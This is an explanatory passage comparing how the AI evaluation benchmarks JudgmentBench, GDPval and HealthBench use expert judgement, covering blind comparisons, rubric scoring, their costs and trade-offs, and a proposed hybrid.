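Expert time is expensive, so evaluators have to decide how to use it. JudgmentBench's lawyers spent 242 hours on their judgements, time that Yang and colleagues value at about $48,500. The paper cites two benchmarks that use experts differently. In GDPval, professionals from many fields, including law, compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In HealthBench, doctors write a rubric for each health conversation, and answers earn or lose points according to it.

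GDPval needs experts to judge each new system, but they can penalise faults that nobody foresaw. They judge its output against a professional's work, as in the Remote Labor Index. However, their verdicts don't show what was wrong, and JudgmentBench suggests that even experienced judges may be swayed by length.

HealthBench needs its doctors mainly at the start. Once they write that an answer about chest pain must tell the user to call an ambulance, somebody with less training, or a program, can check every later answer for it. But if the doctors forget to list a danger, an answer that contains it loses no points for it. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having experts compare answers with a rubric as a guide, without adding up its points, but they haven't tested this.
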